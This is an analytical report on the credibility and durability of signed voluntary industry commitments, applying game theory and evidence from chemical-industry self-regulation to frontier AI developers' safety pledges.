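# Whether industry self-regulation through signed voluntary commitments stays credible and lasts

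## What a signed voluntary commitment is, and what it can lack

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry write the rules that apply to them and do most of the enforcement themselves. They usually do this through voluntary commitments, which are public promises, not required by law, to act in a stated way. Several competitors often make the same promise together by signing a common text, and are then called its signatories. Newspapers, banks, clothing brands and nuclear power station operators have all done this. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, have done so on three main occasions, each hosted by a government.

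Such promises seem odd because each of the rivals would gain by dropping the restraint it promises. Suppose five developers agree to spend two months testing every new model for its usefulness to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A developer that skips the tests reaches customers two months early and still shares in whatever public trust the agreement has earned for the industry. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint, or from a shared reputation, without doing one's share. All five developers can see the temptation, and each knows that the others see it too. A developer that does hold a model back for safety risks losing customers to its rivals during the delay. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back a planned model, Astra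 6.1, which had fallen short of safety standards in internal tests.

### The main AI pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge, to the White House, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Its eight commitments include red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what each model can and cannot do (White House, 2023, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*). On 21 May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the *Frontier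 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the accord"), which promises internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all three sets of commitments.

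### Four instruments

Rival companies can put a promise of restraint into four kinds of document, which differ in practice in who can change the wording and who can punish a breach.

A firm has the most freedom over its own policy. It can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and nobody outside has the standing to punish it for doing so, although employees, customers and journalists can embarrass it. AI developers' safety frameworks are policies of this kind.

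No signatory to a joint pledge to a government can change the shared text alone. The government hosting the pledge usually controls the wording and can issue a new version for the next round of signatories, but it may lack the power to punish companies that break the pledge. Trump called his AI accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and does not assign any federal agency to supervise compliance. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and quietly breaking a public promise may count as deception. Enforcement would depend on how exact the promise was and whether the agency chose to bring a case.

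An industry association owns its code, which members change by a vote or through a board. The association can warn, fine or expel a member that breaks the code. A firm will accept considerable discipline to stay in if its customers or insurers insist on membership, but if membership brings little more than a logo, the firm can resign before it is disciplined. Among frontier developers, the closest to such an association is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members Wang and colleagues list as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

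A contract is the hardest of the four to escape. Changing it normally takes every party's consent, and a party harmed by a breach can go to a court or to an arbitrator, a private judge whose authority the parties accepted in advance. The clothing brands that signed a factory safety agreement in Bangladesh in 2013 gave trade unions this right against them. A contract is therefore enforceable in the full sense, meaning that a breach has a consequence the firm in breach cannot waive, such as a fine, expulsion or a court order. An association's code may be enforceable in this sense too. A firm's own policy is not, and the three AI pledges are enforceable only indirectly, through consumer law.

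One instrument can also contain another. The Seoul commitments are a joint pledge to governments, but most of what the signatories pledged is to write policies of their own. Each signatory promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risk below the thresholds at which it would become intolerable. This is the strongest promise in any of the three texts, but the signatory sets the thresholds itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and its approach "may evolve in the future" so long as it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold, publish its reasons and release a model that would have exceeded the old threshold, all without breaking the commitments.

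### Credibility, durability and three ways to fail

Here, credibility means the degree to which others have reason to expect a firm to keep a promise when keeping it puts the firm at a disadvantage. A promise to do what the firm would have done anyway doesn't help outsiders judge this. The 2023 pledge contains both easy and difficult promises. The eighth commitment, to apply AI to cancer and climate change, is one that any company with an AI product to sell would gladly make. Companies are less comfortable publishing a model's weaknesses and the results of attempts to break it, so outsiders would learn more about a firm's credibility by watching whether it does so.

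A commitment is durable if it keeps its content and its members over time, and they continue to observe it. A credible promise may not be durable, since firms may have every reason to keep it for a year, while it demands little of them, and none once a rival pulls ahead. A text may also survive for a decade because nobody consults it. The 2023 signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented them as a bridge to government action. President Biden's executive order on AI was a large part of that action, but his successor rescinded it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew the commitments.

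A commitment can fail in three ways. Members can leave, either by announcing it or by not joining the next round. The signatories, or whoever controls the text, can weaken the wording. Or members can keep the wording but not follow it. The third failure is the easiest to miss. Anyone can count departures, and anyone with the old version can find a change in wording, but only someone who can see what a firm is doing can tell whether it follows the text. A scheme with full membership and an unchanged text may be working well, or its members may no longer bother to amend or leave it because it doesn't constrain them.

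Changes in wording need careful reading, because a revision can strengthen some parts of a commitment and weaken others. In July 2023, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company well behind the leaders might never have released a model that counted. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it applied to every signatory's next flagship, however far behind the company was. But it also loosened other clauses. Companies now had to attend to the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The passages on red-teaming and information sharing now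 added that companies would act consistently with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Unlike privacy law, contracts are partly a company's own work, so a company that wanted a reason not to share something could probably find one in them.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

The rest of this report looks at two features of voluntary schemes, enforcement and independence. Independence means that the people who write the rules, check conduct or judge breaches are free from the firms they oversee. Both features come in degrees, and a scheme may have one without the other, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each scheme.

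1. Who writes the rules? In the Seoul scheme each company writes its own framework. The signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards together, which gives outsiders no more of a say but does at least expose each company's preferences to its rivals.

2. Who checks? For the 2023 pledge the answer is nobody in particular: Wang and colleagues found that it came with no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence. Elon Musk, who signed the accord for xAI, described it as "grading each other's homework" and thought that better than companies assessing only their own work. It may be. A rival has a motive to find fault, but two rivals who mark each other also have a motive to be kind.

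3. Who pays the checker? An auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no other tie to the client. The accord provides for an independent external auditor, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire one by the end of December 2026.

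4. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing, bad publicity, a fine, expulsion or a court order. It also matters who decides that a breach has occurred, since a penalty that only the offender can trigger is no penalty.

5. How may a member leave? Neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text has a notice period or a procedure for withdrawal. A signatory could stop complying on any day it chose without ever declaring that it had left. A duty to give notice would not hold a determined company, but it would give the others, and the government, time to respond.

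These questions overlap with an older account of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which Rost (2026) applies to AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Bovens's account requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can make the actor justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. Rost compared six arrangements, including US medical device regulation, the European Union's AI Act and nuclear inspection modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories had the weakest institutional design of the six, but Rost included them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

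The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and with six cases Rost could not tell which of two explanations accounts for the pattern. Very capable systems may be inherently hard to hold to account, or the laboratories may have chosen a weak design and could choose a stronger one. The second possibility is the reason to look at other industries, since nuclear operators and clothing brands faced the same choice of design with quite different technology.

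### The standard case for and against

Defenders of self-regulation usually start with speed. Seven companies could sign in July 2023 while the administration was still drafting its executive order, and legislation takes even longer. They also say the companies have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date, as the National Law Review argues in its discussion of the accord. Self-regulation also lets companies try different ways of meeting the same commitment, Wang and colleagues write, and aim for something better than minimal legal risk. Companies can also follow one approach across countries whose laws differ.

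The case against voluntary commitments starts with the lack of a penalty. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, or carry out only the easier part of its promise in a way that nobody can verify. Signing may even do harm, because the public sees a company that appears to be taking serious action and cannot tell whether anything has changed. Wang and colleagues add that well-intentioned companies may also struggle to comply, since a voluntary measure is less likely to change markets and supply chains, and some of the promised steps work only if many firms take them together.

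## Theory: when rivals can hold one another to a promise

No court or regulator can directly punish a company for breaking one of the three AI pledges, but its rivals can, by no longer keeping the promise themselves. The company then loses whatever it was gaining from their restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes fairly exactly when fear of that response is enough to make companies keep a promise.

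### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a simple example, two AI developers have each promised to test every model for two months before release. In each period, say half a year, each developer chooses whether to keep or break the promise without knowing what its rival is doing. The table shows what a developer earns in each case, with the letters economists use for the four payoffs.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
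|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the pledge** | R (reward) = 10 | S (sucker's payoff) = 2 |
| **Firm breaks the pledge** | T (temptation) = 16 | P (punishment) = 6 |

In a simple example with two firms, a firm earns 16 (T) if it alone breaks the pledge, 10 (R) if both keep it, 6 (P) if both break it, and 2 (S) if it alone keeps it. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by breaking the pledge, whatever its rival does, so both break it and earn 6 each instead of 10.

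That is the outcome if the firms play once. If they play repeatedly, each has to consider how its rival will behave after a breach. Suppose each firm keeps the pledge until either one breaks it, after which both break it for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next period's earnings compared with this period's. At a δ of 0.9, earning 100 next period is worth 90 now.

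A firm that always keeps the pledge earns R in every period. The total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A firm that breaks the pledge earns T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6), or 0.6. A firm that breaches gains 6 immediately but loses 4 in every later period. At a δ of 0.6, those later losses are worth 6 today, which equals the gain. A less patient firm, with a lower δ, does better by breaching.

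Passing the threshold makes the pledge sustainable, but the firms may still break it. If each firm expects the other to break the pledge, breaking it is still the best reply, however patient they both are. A public signing ceremony may help by giving each firm some reason to expect the other to keep the pledge.

### Slow detection, fines and a race that may end

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the rival learns of a breach in time to respond in the next period. If the breach goes unanswered for two periods, the offender earns 16 twice. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.6, so δ must be at least about 0.77. If it goes unanswered for four periods, δ must be at least 0.88.

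How fast rivals can detect a breach depends on what they promised. Anyone can notice that a new model came out without a test report, but few outsiders can tell how fast a company is improving its unreleased models, because a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) compares the problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

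A fine reduces the gain from cheating. Suppose a firm that breaks the pledge faces an expected fine of 4, which could be a one-in-ten chance of paying 40. The temptation drops from 16 to 12 and the threshold from 0.6 to (12 − 10)/(12 − 6), or 1/3. The fine is smaller than the 6 a firm gains by cheating, so it would not stop a firm that thought only of the present. It helps because it adds to the loss a firm expects from its rival's response.

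This reasoning assumes there will be a next period, which firms racing for a decisive technical lead may doubt. Suppose a firm's ordinary patience is 0.9, but each period brings a 25% chance that the race ends, after which the pledge no longer affects anyone's earnings. The firm then gives the next period a weight of 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. That is above the 0.6 needed when rivals detect a breach promptly but below the 0.77 needed when they take two periods, so the pledge holds only if detection is prompt. An expected fine of 4 for each period of breach would sustain the pledge even with slow detection, because it would lower the threshold to √(1/3), or about 0.58.

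The example favors the pledge by leaving out any effect of cheating on who wins. If a head start adds another 4 to the temptation, the threshold rises to 10/14, about 0.71, and the pledge fails even under prompt detection. Two firms could also sign in good faith while the end of the race looks far off, then break the pledge a year later because they have come to believe the end is near. At a patience of 0.9, the pledge in the basic example fails if the chance that the race ends is more than one in three per period.

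### What the rivals must stand to lose

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that both firms do better when both hold back than when neither does, which is not true of every AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) sets out a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn only 1 each, while a developer that is unsafe alone earns 2.4 and leaves its rival 0.6. With these payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5, which no δ can reach. Restraint becomes worthwhile only because unsafe work builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe developers earn 59 each, and two unsafe ones earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected payoff once the chance of the loss exceeds about 13%. Executives who think the chance is lower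 do not face a prisoner's dilemma and have little reason, other than appearances, to keep a pledge.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disputes the dilemma on different grounds. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* (2026) reports his view that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. If he is right, restraint is each firm's best choice even without a promise from its rivals, so a pledge adds little.

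Which of these pictures holds depends largely on the size of the shared danger, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting joint restraint is not. If the risk is high enough, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm does better to slow down briefly even if its rival never does.

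At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. The firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one numerical case, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit if the rival keeps racing, against 0.3448 if the leader races from the start. A joint pledge can help most in this range, because each firm's choice to race depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms conceal new models until deployment. Restraint at intermediate risk then lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough, for the same reason that slow detection raised the threshold discussed above.

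Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary promises to slow down. Gan models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by enough. Under a rule binding all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A lab that is free to race needs a reduction of about 0.083, mostly because going faster improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. This threshold is 0.050 with two labs and 0.106 with four, so each extra competitor makes restraint harder.

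In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace that would suit the group, the other two slow only partly and the chance falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would reduce it to 6%. The 75% figure comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrations. The comparison between restraining one lab and restraining all three is more useful than the exact percentages.

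The two papers reach different conclusions about pledges largely because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and sticks to it. The labs therefore cannot watch their rivals and respond to a breach, which is the only thing that sustains a pledge in the repeated game. Real companies do watch each other, so Gan's result is best read as describing cases where they cannot see enough of what their rivals do to respond.

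### Who joins, and what membership is worth

These games take the signatories as given. Research on voluntary environmental programmes covers the earlier question of which firms sign and what they hope to gain.

The public often blames a whole industry for one firm's accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), which draws partly on Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes, discusses the problems that arise when firms share the consequences of failure. These include free-riding, adverse selection (a scheme attracts the members it least wants) and moral hazard (firms take less care once membership protects them).

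Adverse selection can ruin a code. Suppose membership is worth 5 a year to a firm as long as the public believes that all members comply. Compliance costs a careful firm 2 and a careless one 8. If inspectors check every member, only the careful firm joins. If nobody checks, the careless firm also joins, spends nothing on compliance and gains the full 5. After a few scandals the public trusts members less, and the value of membership drops to perhaps 1. The careful firm now pays 2 for something worth 1, so it resigns or stops spending on compliance. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* makes the general point that free-riding and opportunism can drive firms out until the institution collapses. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme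 began without effective outside inspection or a means of punishing members.

Suppose the threat of new law recedes, so that membership in a code loses whatever value it had in keeping legislators away. If the code is inspected, the firms with the highest compliance costs publicly leave. Members of an uninspected code have no reason to leave, because membership is free, but the careful ones stop spending on compliance. An uninspected code can therefore formally outlast an inspected one.

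Prakash and Potoski offer a more hopeful account in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). They argue that a programme can give its members a club good, which is a benefit that members share and outsiders can be kept from enjoying, like a private swimming pool. Here the benefit is the reputation of the programme's brand. A customer who trusts the brand will favour a member over a non-member, which rewards the member for the extra effort. Cleaner air is not a club good, because firms get it whether or not they join. The club still has to monitor its members, because each would like the reputation without the work. It also has to decide how strict to be. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, point to a tension between attracting members and upholding standards, since what a club achieves depends on both how many firms join and what it requires of them.

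The compromise is harder for frontier AI developers than for polluters. If half of an industry joins a strict pollution club, the public still gets half of the reduction in pollution. In a race, a firm that stays outside also increases what members lose by holding back, as with Gan's lone restrained lab. With so few frontier developers, the public may also blame "the AI companies" for an accident without asking who had signed what. Signatories and non-signatories would then share one reputation, and membership would bring no exclusive benefit.

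A club with its own reputation should hold up better than an unchecked code when the threat of law recedes, because regulators' goodwill is only part of what members get. If customers, insurers or investors still care about the brand, members still have a reason to comply and to expel a firm that would damage it.

### Promises made to keep the law away

Some firms restrain themselves to avoid legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the cost to the public of organising and lobbying for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 4. If the industry voluntarily provides restraint worth 6, the public gains nothing by campaigning, because winning would also leave it with 6, and the industry does less than the law would have required. In data on releases of toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found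 that firms cut their releases in response to a greater threat of regulation, which they measured by the growth of conservation groups.

On this theory, a promise weakens gradually as the threat behind it recedes. If a less sympathetic government raises the cost of a successful campaign from 4 to 7, restraint worth 3 is enough to prevent one. If the cost rises above 10, the industry need not offer any restraint. The firms might soften the text of their promise, or leave it unchanged and do less.

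The promise may itself help to reduce the threat of stricter regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which is a good reason for an industry to prefer one pledge signed by every company to several separate policies. It is also a reason for the public to worry, because people who feel reassured may be slow to notice that companies are restraining themselves less.

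Firms may also restrain themselves to influence a law they expect to come anyway. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* cites the aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. One of its executives said that Alcoa supported mandatory climate legislation, and that it was particularly important for the law to credit past reductions when allocating emission permits. A company with that aim has much less reason to continue once it concludes that no law is coming.

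Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a direct bargain between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation. Both can benefit, because an agreement may be more flexible than a statute and cheaper to run. What the firm will accept depends on how likely legislation is. If a law would cost it 20 and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm should accept voluntary measures costing up to 10. If the chance falls to 10%, it should accept at most 2. If the two sides settle on measures costing 8, the firm would do better to risk legislation once the chance of a law drops below 40%.

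A company may not be able to undo what it has already done to meet a commitment. For example, a factory that has installed a filter has no reason to remove it when a new government takes office. Most AI safety commitments, however, require ongoing spending, because a developer has to test each new model and keep paying the people who do it. This suggests that a developer could let them lapse quickly.

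When a threat hangs over a whole industry, free-riding returns, because each firm would like the others to do enough to prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a common emissions target or face a tax, and found that some firms would still take part. Suppose there are six firms, the tax would cost each of them 5, and meeting the target costs 12 in total. Three firms can meet it by paying 4 each, which is less than the tax, while the other three pay nothing. None of the three paying firms gains by dropping out, because the remaining two would have to pay 6 each and would accept the tax instead.

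If the chance of the tax is halved, each firm expects to lose only 2.5. Three firms will no longer pay 4 each, and five are needed to bring the cost down to 2.4 each. Once the chance of the tax is below 40%, even all six firms together would rather risk it. As the threat weakens, the agreement depends on more and more of the industry until it suddenly fails. Under different assumptions, *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* similarly finds that if the benefits of cutting emissions go equally to everyone, no voluntary agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the industry.

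Under these models, the fact that no company withdrew from the 2023 White House pledge after the executive order on AI was revoked is little evidence that the companies kept their promises. With nobody checking compliance, a company responding to the weaker threat of regulation would have cut back on the expensive promises and remained a signatory.

### The Race to the Top

These theories all treat safety as a burden that firms accept to avoid something worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that safety can also give a firm an advantage, and that this advantage spreads good practice to its rivals. He calls this the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay in which he also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, describes how this is supposed to work. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that a responsible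 company publishes, and its detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Above all, its practices attract talented people, and other companies then match those practices so as not to lose out.

Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect from customers and the media at times, and thinks these pressures work best when the responsible company is in the lead.

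In terms of the earlier example, Amodei is saying that the payoffs in the table are wrong. Suppose that a firm that openly breaks the pledge loses staff and customers worth 3 to the rival that keeps it. The temptation falls from 16 to 13, and the threshold from 0.6 to 3/7, about 0.43. If the loss is 4, a firm whose rival breaks the pledge earns 2 + 4 = 6 by keeping it, as much as it would by breaking it too. If the loss is more than 6, keeping the pledge is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the firms no longer need patience, retaliation or law to sustain it. The strong version of the argument therefore assumes that a firm would lose more in recruits and customers than it would gain by cheating.

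Rivals may well match one another's promises when the practices are easy to adopt and visible. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it, according to The Indian Express. This fits the pattern Amodei describes, at least at the stage of promising. The pattern should also survive a change of government, since the reward comes from staff and customers.

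Rivals have less reason to copy safety practices that are expensive, as some of Amodei's own examples show. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a list of nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and by his account it probably gave up a large part of its lead. He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for safety, but a race to the top also needs competitors to follow, and a competitor that wins business from a cautious firm has a reason not to.

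The argument fails altogether when nobody can see the breach, because recruits cannot turn down a company over something they don't know about. If a firm can cheat unnoticed for two periods, it keeps its staff and customers during that time, and the threshold is again 0.77, the same as if they did not care. Staff and customers also have little power if every leading company drops a practice at about the same time, since they have nowhere better to go.

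Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to leaving so much power with its chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. One would also expect such a change from a firm that gains less from caution than it loses by falling behind.

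In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic on its own to admitting outside evaluators, and called their presence the key to verifying any promise about speed. He wanted companies across the industry to coordinate on limits to speed itself, rather than relying on market rewards to slow the race. He said some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

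## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members in other industries

Theory leaves open whether a pledge without penalties changes what firms do. Some older industries offer evidence, because records exist both for firms that signed a voluntary code and for firms that did not. An industry's own account of its progress is less useful. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants. That figure may well be accurate, but it does not show what the industry's code achieved, since the companies might have cut as much without it.

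### Members differ before they join

Comparing members with non-members can mislead badly. Between 1988 and 2001, American chemical plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care, the industry's code, had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. The members' rate was about 40% higher, but it is likelier that firms with large and hazardous plants had more reason to join than that joining made plants more dangerous.

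Simple comparisons of members and non-members are open to selection bias, which can work in either direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, such a comparison makes the code look less effective than it is. If the firms that join would have cut pollution anyway, the comparison credits the code with reductions it did not cause.

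Researchers can reduce the bias by matching each member with a non-member that seemed equally likely to join, based on size, location and other characteristics, and comparing only within the pairs. This adjusts for measured differences, but it would miss an unrecorded one, such as members' managers caring more about safety.

Comparing how members and non-members change over time can account for unmeasured differences between them, as long as those differences stay constant. Suppose members' emissions fall from 100 to 75 after their association adopts a new rule, while non-members' emissions fall from 80 to 65. Members cut 25, but non-members cut 15 without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a cut of 10. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have cut by the same amount without the rule.

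The most ambitious approach uses an instrument, which is something that changes a firm's chance of joining but affects its conduct in no other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana is more likely to belong to a member firm. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If plants like the one in Louisiana are no cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, membership is probably not helping. But Dow's engineers might apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, and the method has to assume that this makes little difference.

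### Responsible Care and toxic pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and every member had to adopt it.

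The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what procedures firms should have but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

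King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which larger plants must report their emissions whether or not their owners are members. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

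Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, which fits the theory of adverse selection. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, and chance alone would rarely produce it. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, they still estimated slower improvement among members, but chance could easily have produced that result. With those controls, information about membership comes only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

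King and Lenox also looked at the years before the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about 2. They suggest this may be because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to firms that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but among the non-members that this kind of comparison uses as its baseline. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving too.

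Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for selection more thoroughly. They compiled employment figures for each plant because the production data in the federal register were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their instruments for membership included conditions at a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. In a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership was associated with roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee in a simple regression. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not.

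The version published in 2013 was less favourable. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years, and estimated that membership increased toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate membership set a plant back about four years. The large change between the two versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and the favourable end of the draft's 95% confidence interval was a reduction of only 2%.

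In King and Lenox's explanation, a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works like insurance. A member can point to the code when campaigners or a court ask whether it has been careless, so it faces less pressure to spend money on improvements.

### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care has a better record on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their instrument for membership was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required it to control. A firm with a high share gives up little by promising to pollute less, so it is more likely to join, but equipment that cleans exhaust air does not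 prevent accidents such as falls. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

That estimate is probably too high, because it implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at plants outside the programme. It also rests on only 304 accidents and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Matching gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Still, both methods showed fewer accidents among members, whereas the same two economists found the opposite for pollution.

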